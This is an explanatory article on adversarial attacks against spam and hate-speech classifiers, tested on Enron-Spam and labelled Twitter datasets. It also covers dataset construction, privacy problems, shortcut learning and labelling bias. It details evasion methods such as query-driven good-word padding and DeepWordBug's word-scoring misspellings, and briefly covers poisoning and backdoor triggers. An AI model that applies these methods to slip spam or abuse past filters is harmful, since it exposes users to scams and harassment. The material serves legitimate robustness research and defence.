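# Enron email and Twitter posts as test sets for attacks on spam and abuse classifiers

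## Why spam and abuse filtering is a security problem

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. Email providers use classifiers as spam filters, which separate spam from ham (legitimate email). Social media companies use them to find hate speech, offensive language, spam and rumours in posts. Most of these classifiers learn from a large collection of messages that people have labelled. A training algorithm works out which words and other features go with which label. The developers then measure accuracy, the share of messages the classifier labels correctly, on a test set kept out of training.

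A classifier's accuracy on a test set predicts its accuracy in use only if later messages resemble those in the test set, and spammers and abusive posters change their messages to avoid detection. They misspell telltale words, add harmless text, or change whatever else seems to trigger the filter. Researchers therefore also test classifiers on messages that they have altered as a determined sender might. Many of these tests use the Enron corpus, the emails of about 150 Enron employees that became public after the US energy regulator investigated the company, or Twitter (now X) posts labelled for spam, hate speech, offensive language or rumour.

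### What makes a task security-relevant

A classification task is security-relevant if someone gains from a particular error and can adapt to the classifier to cause it. A spammer gains when a filter labels an advertisement as ham, and can rewrite the advertisement until that happens. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes this situation from the ordinary drift of language. Topics and vocabulary shift over time in any stream of email, and learning algorithms exist that cope with this. In spam filtering, the shift depends on the filter, because spammers have a reason to stop using a word once the filter penalises it.

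Abuse detection fits the same definition. Someone who posts hate speech wants the target to read it and the platform's filter to miss it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes people altering their posts for this purpose.

Research on attacks has relied heavily on film-review sentiment, where a classifier labels reviews as positive or negative. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) surveyed earlier papers and found that most used sentiment or other tasks without a security side. Unlike a spammer, a reviewer who disliked a film has little reason to want a program to misclassify what they wrote. A studio might want to flood a website with praise, but it would write positive reviews, which the classifier would label correctly.

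The two kinds of task also differ in what an attacker may change. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) point out that if "good" is replaced with "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer, so the change doesn't reveal a flaw. They therefore allowed only swaps between words of similar meaning and the same part of speech, and could fool a sentiment classifier with one or two swaps on just 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. A spammer has more freedom, because adding three paragraphs about cookery to an advertisement for pills looks odd but doesn't stop it from selling pills. Chen and colleagues conclude that a real attacker's main goals are to get past the filter and keep the harmful meaning, and that hiding the alteration from human readers is secondary, though they grant that fluent spam probably gets more replies than garbled spam.

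### The first attacks on spam filters

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on attacks against machine learning to work on spam filters in 2004, beginning with Dalvi and colleagues. It calls the starting date often given, 2014, a misconception.

Dalvi and colleagues described filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter's owner, both of whom face losses. Each change the spammer makes to a message makes it a slightly worse advertisement, but the spammer earns a fixed reward if the message gets through. The spammer does best by finding the changes that would pass the filter with the smallest loss, and making them only if that loss is less than the reward. The filter's owner responds with a second filter built on the assumption that spammers behave this way. For each incoming message, the second filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages for which this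 message would be the disguise with the smallest loss.

They tested the game on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The first filter missed 94 spam messages when nobody attacked it, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. The second filter missed 93 under the same attack. Replacing words with synonyms worked less well against the first filter, which missed 408 messages, but better against the second, which missed 164.

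These figures overstate how well the defence works, because each player in the experiment had full knowledge of the other's costs and the spammer also had full knowledge of the first filter. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and it never reached a stable state. When spammers overused words that indicated legitimate email, those words stopped doing so. Spammers then dropped them, and the words began to indicate legitimate email again.

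The following year Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied a spammer who knows much less. Their "good word" attack adds words typical of ham and leaves the rest of the message alone. It works because many spam filters are linear. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, a common type that treats words as independent of one another, the weight of a word is

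weight = ln( P(word | spam) / P(word | ham) ),

so words more common in spam have positive weights and words more common in ham have negative ones.

Suppose that a filter blocks every email with a score above 0, and a spam email scores +4. The spammer appends innocent words that contribute −0.5 each. Seven words lower the score to +0.5, which is still blocked, but an eighth lowers it to 0, which passes. With natural logarithms, a word with a weight of −0.5 is only about 1.65 times as common in ham as in spam. The spammer doesn't have to change the sales pitch, because the added words offset the score of its suspicious ones.

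A real spammer first has to find the good words. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. The maximum entropy filter is also linear, but it sets all its weights jointly to separate the two classes. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been padding their messages with random words. A spammer could do better, without any contact with the filter, by adding the words whose frequency in ordinary English text was highest relative to their frequency in a public archive of spam.

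A spammer who could send test messages did even better. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and changes words one at a time to find a message that the filter only just blocks. The spammer then adds each dictionary word in turn to this borderline message. Any word that gets the message past the filter is a good word, and the spammer makes further comparisons to find the strongest ones.

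| How the spammer chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes (test messages sent) | Words needed, maximum entropy (test messages sent) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The table gives the number of words a spammer must add to get half of the previously blocked spam through. The guessing row shows the result for whichever of four sources of English text worked best against each filter. The best source for one filter was the worst for the other, so a spammer who didn't know which source to use would probably need to add more words.

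At the same rate of lost legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, so it would have done better in an ordinary test. But nine well-chosen words were enough to get spam past it half the time. Its accuracy came with some very large weights, and its most negative feature alone provided 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Adding up to 100 of the best words to each message made the original naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the original maximum entropy filter 99.9% less. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. How long that lasts depends on whether the spammer or the filter's owner adapts faster, and Lowd and Meek assumed that the owner does.

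Training on attacked messages with their correct labels is now called adversarial training, and later results are more modest. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it on a neural network that sorts news stories by topic, then generated new attacks against the retrained network. Their attack's success rate fell from 98% to 69%.

### What the attacker can touch and see

A threat model states what an attacker wants, can change and can find out. Without one, a claim that a filter is robust has no definite meaning.

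The good-word attack is an evasion attack, meaning the sender changes a message so that an already trained classifier mislabels it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns to make errors. Spam filters are exposed to poisoning because many of them retrain on the mail they receive, and anyone can send mail. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model output the attacker's chosen label whenever a message contains a particular word or pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts evasion and poisoning under separate headings and lists backdoors under poisoning. An attacker who controls the model file can also plant a backdoor by editing the model directly.

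Attackers also differ in their aims. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes attacks that let harmful messages through from attacks that cause so many errors that the filter becomes useless. It also separates attacks on one chosen message from attacks on messages in general. A spammer usually does not care which advertisement arrives, but a business might want the filter to block a competitor's email orders.

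For evasion, the most important question is what the attacker can learn from the classifier, and three levels of access are common in the literature:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker sees the model's internals. The method of Ebrahimi and colleagues uses the model's gradients, which show how its error would respond to small changes in the input, to estimate the most damaging change of a single letter without trying every letter.
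- In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's confidence. If a misspelling lowers the spam score from 0.97 to 0.90, the attacker knows to keep it, even though the filter still blocks the message.
- In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only whether the message passed. Most single changes then produce no visible effect, which is why Lowd and Meek first had to construct a borderline message.

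Papers often call both score-based and decision-based attacks "black-box", which hides a large difference in difficulty. Chen and colleagues argue that only the decision-based setting matches the situation of someone trying to post abuse, who learns only whether the post went up. An attacker may also prepare messages against a private copy or a similar model, then send them to the real target. Researchers call it transfer when these messages succeed, and it can let the attacker prepare them with little or no contact with the target.

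An attacker who can see only a filter's decisions is slowed down but not stopped. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied linear filters that record only which words are present. They proved that, if every change counts equally, an attacker can find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In their experiments, the typical disguise took 23 changes for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy, within 17% of the minimum. Finding it took about 261,000 and 119,000 test messages respectively when the attacker chose from a dictionary of 23,000 words, and about 25,000 and 10,000 with a list of the thousand most common words. These figures exclude runs in which the search could not start, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other.

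How many test messages are worth sending depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, whereas even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked messages that end up mislabelled, normally counted among those that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on messages after the attack has changed them. If the attacker goes after every message, and messages that were already mislabelled stay mislabelled, one measure converts into the other:

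robust accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

If an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 99% to 40%, it has flipped 59 of every 99 correctly labelled messages, a success rate of about 60%.

Accuracy under attack depends heavily on whether every message is attacked. Spammers rewrite spam and leave other people's ham alone. Suppose a filter is 99% accurate on both spam and ham, and the same attack, with the same 60% success rate, touches only the spam. If half the test set is spam, overall accuracy falls to about 70%. If a tenth is spam, it falls only to about 93%. A reader who sees 40% in one paper and 93% in another could easily think the second filter is stronger.

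The starting accuracy also matters. If an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 40%, it has flipped half of the correctly labelled messages, but a paper that counts every mislabelled message as a success would report a 60% success rate.

Two further measures, query count and validity, describe how much effort an attack takes and how useful its results are. A query is a message submitted to the classifier to see how it responds, and researchers usually report the average number of queries per attacked message. A changed message is valid if it still does what its sender wants, such as insult, sell or lead to a link, and researchers generally need human judges to decide this. If an attack changes the classifier's decision on 80% of spam messages, but judges find that only half of those still make sense as advertisements, the attack works on only 40%.

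A backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on ordinary messages, so backdoors need a separate measure. The label flip rate is the share of messages from outside the attacker's target class that the model assigns to that class when the trigger is added. If the target class is ham and a backdoored filter labels 190 of 200 spam messages containing the trigger as ham, the label flip rate is 95%.

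### Lost mail and delivered spam

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, although some errors matter more to users than others. A spam message that gets through wastes a moment of the reader's time, while a legitimate message that gets lost may be a job offer or a customer's order. Huang and colleagues add that losing legitimate mail is a security problem, because a user whose filter keeps hiding it is likely to switch the filter off and then see all the spam.

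Dalvi and colleagues quantified this difference by giving the filter 1 point for each correct decision and deducting 1 point for each delivered spam message and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each lost legitimate one. If the penalty for losing a legitimate message is *c*, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + *c*)/2 to 1. It should therefore be about 85% sure with a penalty of 10, about 98% with 100 and 99.8% with 1,000. Higher penalties let more spam through even when nobody is attacking. On Ling-Spam, the ordinary filter missed 94, 124 and 165 of the 481 spam messages at penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000.

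Raising the threshold to protect legitimate mail also makes the attacker's work easier. If the filter's owner in the worked example raises it from 0 to 2, the spam email that scored +4 needs four innocent words instead of eight. Lowd and Meek saw the same effect with their Hotmail filters. They had set the threshold so that the filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable to good words.

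## How the Enron and Twitter test sets were made

Researchers need legitimate mail to measure how much of it a filter loses, and such mail is much harder to get than spam. Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, points out that capturing everything that reaches an inbox is simple, but getting permission to publish it from the owner and all their correspondents is nearly impossible. The Enron emails avoided this problem because a government investigation made them public, regardless of whether their writers agreed.

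### From the regulator to research use

Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) released the emails on 26 March 2003, according to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* reports that the original release contained 1.5 million emails and that the files had technical faults.

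According to *Enron Email Dataset* (Cohen, 2015), Leslie Kaelbling of MIT later bought the data, and researchers at the institute SRI repaired it for CALO, a project to build a software assistant that learns from its user. William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University then distributed the repaired version, which comes mostly from senior managers' mailboxes and has no attachments. The Linguistic Data Consortium counts 517,431 emails in it, dated 1999 to 2002.

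Many of the Enron messages are duplicates. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, started with 619,446 messages from 158 users and kept 200,399. They discarded software-generated folders such as "all_documents", which often held copies of messages filed elsewhere. About 62% of the remaining messages belonged to a thread, meaning an exchange with the same subject line among the same people. If researchers split such mail into training and test sets at random, an email can end up in one set and its reply in the other, which makes the test easier than it should be.

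The corpus also contains some spam. The largest thread Klimt and Yang found was 1,124 nearly identical messages in the deleted items of Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman. The messages demanded that he donate the proceeds of his Enron share sales. Klimt and Yang thought they looked like spam, although they read more like an organised protest. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) defines spam as unsolicited bulk email. That definition could cover the protest, but a classifier that processes one message at a time can't determine whether the recipient asked for it or how many copies the sender mailed.

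### Privacy objections

The people whose email is in the Enron corpus never volunteered for research. Cohen asks researchers to be sensitive to those people's privacy and to remember that many of them had no part in the conduct under investigation. His version leaves out some messages at the request of affected employees. He has also withdrawn the 2004, 2009 and 2011 versions, and asks anyone who still has one to replace it with the May 2015 version or make the same changes to it.

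EDRM, an organisation that works on handling electronic evidence, distributed a larger release for testing legal search software, and this version had more serious problems. In 2013, ten years after the emails became public, the company BeyondRecognition reported that the release contained more than 7,500 unredacted social security numbers, credit card numbers, dates of birth, home addresses and phone numbers, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology site. Some of them belonged to employees' spouses and children. *Nuix and EDRM republish Enron data set* (2013) describes how the software company Nuix then removed more than 10,000 items.

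These counts don't carry over to the spam test sets, which are much smaller and have no attachments. Corrections to the main corpus don't reach older copies automatically. Enron-Spam, the filtering set described below, dates from 2006, before Cohen's three later versions. Anyone can read its messages online. The TREC 2005 spam corpus, also built from Enron mail, has stricter terms. The University of Waterloo's *Agreement for use of the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus* limits it to research and development, and lets users publish analyses of its language only if nobody could reconstruct the messages from them.

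### Enron-Spam

*Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* (Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras, 2006) introduced Enron-Spam to test filters that learn from one person's mail. Some earlier public sets had replaced words with number codes to protect privacy. Enron-Spam keeps the actual text, which researchers need to test attacks that misspell words or add innocent sentences.

The set has six subsets, each pairing one Enron employee's ham with spam from outside the company. The spam comes from four sources: the SpamAssassin filter's public corpus, Project Honeypot (which collects spam through decoy addresses), Bruce Guenter's collection, and mail that Georgios Paliouras, one of the three authors, had collected. *User-centered Spam Detection using Linear and Non-Linear Machine Learning Models* (Singh, 2019) gives the composition as follows.

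| Subset | Ham mailbox | Spam source | Ham | Spam | Ham dates | Spam dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | farmer-d | Paliouras | 3,672 | 1,500 | Dec 1999–Jan 2002 | Dec 2003–Sep 2005 |
| 2 | kaminski-v | SpamAssassin and Project Honeypot | 4,361 | 1,496 | Dec 1999–May 2001 | May 2001–Sep 2005 |
| 3 | kitchen-l | Guenter | 4,012 | 1,500 | Feb 2001–Feb 2002 | Aug 2004–Jul 2005 |
| 4 | williams-w3 | Paliouras | 1,500 | 4,500 | Apr 2001–Feb 2002 | Dec 2003–Sep 2005 |
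| 5 | beck-s | SpamAssassin and Project Honeypot | 1,500 | 3,675 | Jan 2000–May 2001 | May 2001–Sep 2005 |
| 6 | lokay-m | Guenter | 1,500 | 4,500 | Jun 2000–Mar 2002 | Aug 2004–Jul 2005 |

Together, the subsets contain 16,545 ham and 17,171 spam messages, or 33,716 in all. Some later papers swap the ham and spam totals.

Before combining the messages, Metsis and colleagues removed mail the mailbox owners had sent and stripped headers and formatting code, leaving only the subject and body. They also dropped spam in non-Latin alphabets, which a filter could have recognised from the script alone.

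They then arranged each subset to resemble a working inbox. They kept the ham and the spam each in their original order, but inserted the spam into randomly chosen gaps between ham messages, so that the proportion of spam rose and fell over time. The filter trained on the first 100 messages and labelled the next 100, then trained on all 200 and labelled the following 100, and so on. Splitting the messages randomly into training and test sets, which is more common in machine learning, loses this order, so the filter can train on spam that is newer than the spam it is tested on.

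The subsets also differ in difficulty. Singh reports that the filters became nearly perfect on subset 4 after processing a fairly small part of it, while their results on subset 1 kept fluctuating. A result on one subset therefore does not reliably predict results on the whole set.

Some correct labels are hard to infer from the text. In one message in the Hugging Face copy of Enron-Spam, an employee forwards an email from a supposed colonel seeking help with a financial arrangement, and asks whether the company can block such messages. The message is correctly labeled ham, but it contains the scammer's text as well as the employee's complaint.

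### Other sets built from Enron mail

The TREC 2005 spam corpus is larger. The University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus* lists 92,189 messages, 52,790 of them spam and 39,399 ham. The corpus was built for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by NIST, where 17 organisations entered 53 filters.

Like Enron-Spam, the TREC 2005 public spam corpus combines Enron ham with later spam from elsewhere, but it keeps the headers. The organisers therefore altered the spam so that it seemed to have reached the same recipients, through the same mail servers, in the same period as the ham. Cormack had worried that some filters would detect the forgery, but concluded from the results that none did. He compared the results with those on three private corpora, each containing all the ham and spam that one person had received over a period. The scores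 differed somewhat, but the overall results were similar. This suggests that the altered headers did not distort the results much, though the ham and spam message bodies still came from different writers in different years.

Two other sets use Enron mail for a different task, detecting sensitive information. EDENCE labels text about tampering with evidence, and FAS labels text about transactions under certain financial accounting standards. Chen and colleagues included both in the collection of security tasks they proposed for attack research. The attacker here would be someone inside a company who wants to get a sensitive message past a filter on outgoing mail.

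### Learning the source instead of the spam

All the ham in Enron-Spam comes from one company, and all the spam comes from outside it. In every subset, the spam begins in the month the ham ends or later, with a gap of two and a half years in subset 3. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising Enron's mail, or mail from 2001, without learning much about spam. Machine-learning researchers call such clues shortcuts. Removing the headers doesn't eliminate them, because the bodies still contain employees' names, project names and the office codes that Enron's mail program inserted into forwarded messages.

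The naive Bayes weights described earlier show how strong such a clue can be. Suppose the word "enron" appears in 40% of ham messages and 0.1% of spam messages. Its weight is ln(0.001/0.4), or about −6. The spam email that scored +4 in the earlier example needed eight innocent words to get through, but adding "enron" alone would lower its score to −2.

A shortcut like this can make a filter seem weaker or more robust than it is. An attacker who adds Enron's business vocabulary to spam will do extremely well in the test, although the same words would do little against a hospital's filter. An attacker who only misspells the suspicious words may do badly, because the message still looks nothing like Enron mail.

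Some of this learning is legitimate for a personal filter, though. Metsis and colleagues studied filters trained for one user, and a filter for an energy trader's inbox should learn that messages about gas contracts are probably ham. The problem arises when researchers use the same data to draw conclusions about a filter that serves millions of users.

One way to check for shortcuts is to train a classifier to identify which dataset a text came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this with 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts for language models. A linear classifier using internal features of the language model Llama 3.1 8B identified the correct dataset for 95.4% of held-out prompts, compared with 5.6% expected from guessing. The Enron and spam collections contain emails rather than prompts, but they differ in author, purpose and date, so there is little reason to expect them to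 be harder to tell apart.

A more direct check is to train a filter on one corpus and test it on another. *AURA* (2026), a paper on detecting email threats, says that such tests are rare in spam research. It reports one in which the share of spam caught fell to 89.7% on an unseen corpus. A fall like this doesn't prove that the filter had learned a shortcut, because the new corpus may contain newer kinds of spam, or its makers may have defined spam differently.

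The corpora in such a test also need to be independent, but the well-known ones overlap. Enron-Spam and the TREC 2005 corpus both take their ham from Enron, so a filter that has learned to recognise Enron mail will do well on both. Subsets 2 and 5 of Enron-Spam contain spam from the SpamAssassin corpus, which researchers often use as a separate test set. Singh made six new subsets by pairing the same employees with different spam sources. These subsets can show whether a filter depends on a particular pairing, but their ham still comes from Enron and their spam from outside.

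*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers a different explanation for why phishing detectors (classifiers for emails that try to steal passwords or money) do poorly on new data. It argues that informal writing in the Enron mail acts as natural noise that confuses models. Its evidence is an audit in which a language model searched for text that might mislead a classifier and flagged 242 of 6,622 Enron messages, about 4%. But the same model flagged 265 of 3,727 messages in a set of modern phishing email, about 7%, so the audit gives little reason to single out Enron.

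Old corpora are also included in newer, larger ones, sometimes with their labels misread. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) used a collection that merges seven spam corpora, including Enron, TREC, SpamAssassin and Ling-Spam. The paper had to correct the labelling because the positive label meant spam, not phishing. Its main source, a set of 365,448 messages from the data-science site Kaggle, contained 12,477 label conflicts, which were resolved by majority vote.

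### Labelled tweets

Twitter posts were easier to collect than email because they were already public and the company let researchers search them with software. Finding enough abuse was difficult because hate speech makes up a small part of posts, so labellers given a random sample would read mostly harmless tweets.

For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues searched Twitter for a list of words and phrases that users of the website Hatebase had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users, whose timelines contained 85.4 million tweets. From these, they randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a term from the list. At least three paid workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The instructions defined hate speech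 as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to degrade or insult its members, and workers were told to consider context as well as individual words.

The final set has 24,802 tweets with a majority label, though later work sometimes wrongly gives the number as 200,000 or more. About 5% are hate speech, 76% are offensive and 17% are neither. The workers unanimously labeled 1.3% of the tweets as hate speech.

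This imbalance makes overall scores misleading. A classifier that called every tweet offensive would be right 76% of the time. Davidson and colleagues' classifier reached an overall F1 score of 0.90, which combines precision (the share of tweets given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of tweets deserving a label that get it). For hate speech alone, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. It mistook only about 5% of offensive tweets for hate speech, but offensive tweets are about 15 times as common as hateful ones, so these mistakes outnumbered the roughly 760 hateful tweets it caught. These scores may also be too high, because the researchers trained the final model on the whole set and then had it label the same tweets.

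Because of the low recall, the classifier misses nearly 40% of the hate speech even before an attacker disguises any of it. Researchers can avoid this problem by merging hate speech and offensive language into a single abusive class, but then about 81% of the tweets fall into that class, and most of those are offensive but not hate speech.

Three other sets appear in attack research:

- Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, had crowd workers label about 80,000 tweets as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. They began with a random sample of Twitter's stream and added tweets that were more likely to be abusive.
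- OffensEval 2019, a public competition, used 14,100 tweets, about a third of them offensive. The organisers searched for phrases such as "you are" and for political terms. The labels record whether a tweet is offensive, whether it has a target, and whether the target is a person, a group or something else.
- The UtkML set comes from a spam-detection competition on Kaggle. It has about 12,000 training tweets labelled "spam" or "quality", along with details such as the account's number of followers. No research paper accompanies it to explain who chose the labels or by what definition.

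### Keywords, authors and dialect

Searching by keyword determines what kinds of abuse a test set contains. Every tweet in Davidson and colleagues' set includes a term from the Hatebase list. The set therefore leaves out hateful tweets that contain no listed term, including those that disguise a slur with an unlisted spelling. The harmless tweets are unusual too, since many were included because they contain a listed word like "bird" or "charlie". Davidson and colleagues found that their classifier tended to miss hateful tweets without slurs, and recommended looking for training data that doesn't depend on particular keywords. A classifier that relies on a few slurs is also easy to evade by misspelling them.

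A few users can dominate a test set. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) found that two accounts had written most of the hateful tweets in a popular collection by Waseem and Hovy. A classifier can do well on such data by learning how two people write, much as it can learn how Enron employees write. When they made sure that no user appeared in both the training and test data, the classifiers did much worse. The problem is probably milder in Davidson and colleagues' set, which has fewer tweets than there were users to sample from, although users who tweeted more were more likely to be included.

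The labels also reflect the people who assigned them. Davidson and colleagues noticed that the workers tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. They also found mistakes, including a tweet labelled as hate speech that criticised the name of the Washington Redskins football team.

Dialect causes a more systematic error. Davidson and colleagues note that some African Americans use a word in everyday conversation that others read as a slur. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that labellers were more likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. Classifiers trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African American authors. Labellers called fewer of these tweets offensive when Sap and colleagues prompted them to consider the writer's dialect or race.

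These errors affect attack results as well as fairness. Suppose a harmless tweet in African American English is labeled "offensive" and the classifier gives the same answer. An attack that changes the answer to "neither" counts as a success, even though the new answer is correct. If a tweet is instead wrongly labeled "neither", a classifier that flags it appears wrong before the attack, so the tweet is left out of the success rate.

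### Tweets that disappear

Twitter's rules encouraged researchers to share tweet IDs instead of text, so that a tweet deleted by its author would also disappear from research data. Anyone using such a set had to download the tweets again and received only those that still existed. Abusive posts are especially likely to disappear, because the platform removes them and suspends the accounts behind them. Two teams that download the same IDs a year apart can therefore test on different data, with the worst abuse missing from the later copy.

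In 2023 Twitter began charging for the programming interface that researchers had used to download tweets for free. Sets shared as text, including Davidson and colleagues', remain usable, but sets shared only as tweet ID numbers have become expensive to rebuild. Collecting a new set also costs far more than it did in 2017. The research therefore still relies on old tweets, whose slang, targets and methods of disguise are years out of date.

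### The case for using them anyway

Cohen wrote that he knew of no substantial public collection of real email other than Enron's. Researchers can instead use private mail, as the TREC organisers did for three of their four corpora, but then outsiders can't inspect the messages or repeat the test on their own computers. They can also write or generate artificial email, but then the results depend on how well it imitates real email.

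Shared data also makes results easier to compare. If two papers attack filters trained on the same messages, a difference between their results is more likely to come from the attacks or the filters. This holds only if the papers also use the same subsets, split the data the same way and attack the same class of messages. Cormack found that popular open-source filters performed neither as well nor as badly on the TREC corpora as earlier reports had claimed, and argued that only a standard evaluation could settle such claims.

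The age and origin of the data matter least when researchers compare one classifier with itself before and after a change. If an attack that swaps letters for similar-looking symbols defeats a filter on Enron-Spam, it exposes a weakness in how the filter processes text. That weakness will probably affect other mail too, though the size of the effect is less certain to carry over. The Enron emails are also included in the Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models. A model trained on some of the test messages may label them more accurately than it would label new mail.

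## Misspelled words against an Enron spam filter

Besides padding a message with innocent words, a spammer can misspell the words that mark it as spam and rely on the reader to recognise them anyway. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, automated this with DeepWordBug, a score-based attack that changes a letter or two in each of a few carefully chosen words.

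The paper has two versions with different experiments. One tests the attack on Enron spam and film reviews, and reports that accuracy on Enron fell from 99% to about 40%. QData, the research group's website, lists the same figures beside the paper's 2018 IEEE workshop publication. The other version covers eight datasets and reports average falls of 68% for one type of model and 48% for another.

### Choosing which words to misspell

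Trying every misspelling of every word would take far too many queries, so DeepWordBug first estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's answer. It does this by submitting parts of the message and comparing the scores. Let F be the classifier's score for a piece of text, and let the message consist of the words x₁ to xₙ. The head score of word i is

head(xᵢ) = F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

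which is the change in the score when word i joins the words before it. Words that come later can matter too, so the tail score makes the same comparison from the other end:

tail(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ).

The combined score is head(xᵢ) + λ × tail(xᵢ), where the attacker chooses the tail's weight, λ. The paper's pseudocode subtracts in the opposite order for the tail, which is probably a mistake because it would make the two scores offset each other. The eight-dataset version adds a simpler measure, the replace-one score, which is the drop in F when an unknown word replaces only word i.

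Gao and colleagues say the head score takes little computation because their target networks process a message word by word and produce all the partial scores in one pass. An outside attacker wouldn't see those partial scores and would have to submit each fragment separately. The Enron emails in the two-dataset experiment average 149 words, so computing the head and tail scores for one email takes about 300 queries. When the attacker sees only the filter's decisions, DeepWordBug's success on Enron-Spam drops almost to zero.

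### How one typo erases a word

DeepWordBug edits the words in order, starting with the highest-ranked. It can replace a letter with a random one ("Team" becomes "Texm"), delete a letter ("Tem"), insert a letter ("Tezam") or swap two neighbouring letters ("Taem"). To keep the message readable, the attack limits how much it edits. The two-dataset version may change at most 20 words. The eight-dataset version limits the edit distance to 30. Edit distance is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that separate the new text from the old. A swap counts as two, so the limit allows 30 replacements or 15 swaps.

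Such small edits work because many text classifiers process whole words rather than individual letters. A word-level model has a fixed dictionary and converts each word in it to a list of numbers learned in training. Every string outside the dictionary gets the same list, the one for "unknown". The misspelling "thuosands" therefore gets the same list as any random string of letters, and its similarity to "thousands" is lost.

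A random edit seldom turns one dictionary word into another. There are about 8 billion strings of seven letters, and Gao and colleagues say a typical dictionary has at most 30,000 words. The type of edit therefore makes little difference, except that swaps use up the limit twice as fast. The attack also worked about equally well on models with dictionaries of 5,000 to 20,000 words.

One of the Enron spam messages has a subject line promising breaking news and text offering to save the reader thousands by refinancing at 3.23% interest. The spammer had already split "refinance" into "ref inance" to disguise it. The model's preprocessing dropped the punctuation and numbers and treated both "inance" and "Interest" as unknown, but the model still gave the message a spam score of 1.00.

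DeepWordBug then scores each remaining word. Suppose the text up to "breaking" gets a spam score of 0.40 and adding "news" raises it to 0.65, so the head score of "news" is 0.25. If the text from "news" onwards scores 0.99, and 0.94 without "news", the word's tail score is 0.05. With λ set to 1, its combined score is 0.30. These numbers are invented, since the paper includes only the score of the whole message. In the part of the altered message that Gao and colleagues print, "news" has become "nwes" and "thousands" has become "thuosands". The spam score fell to 0.14, and the model labelled the message as ham.

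Gao and colleagues cite psychologists' finding that jumbled letters slow reading by about 11%, but they rely on their own judgement that most people could read their altered messages without trouble.

### The results on Enron mail

The two-dataset version attacked two LSTMs, neural networks that read text in order and carry information forward. One read each message forwards and the other in both directions. The eight-dataset version attacked a word-level LSTM and a Char-CNN, a network that reads individual characters and so has no dictionary of words. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on Enron mail.

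| How the attack chose the words | LSTM, 20 words | Two-way LSTM, 20 words | Word-LSTM, edit distance 30 | Char-CNN, edit distance 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 95.6 |
| At random | 74.5 | 75.5 | 67.8 | 85.5 |
| White-box comparison method | 84.9 | 80.1 | 76.7 | 69.0 |
| One word removed or replaced at a time | 82.2 | 82.6 | 39.1 | 76.4 |
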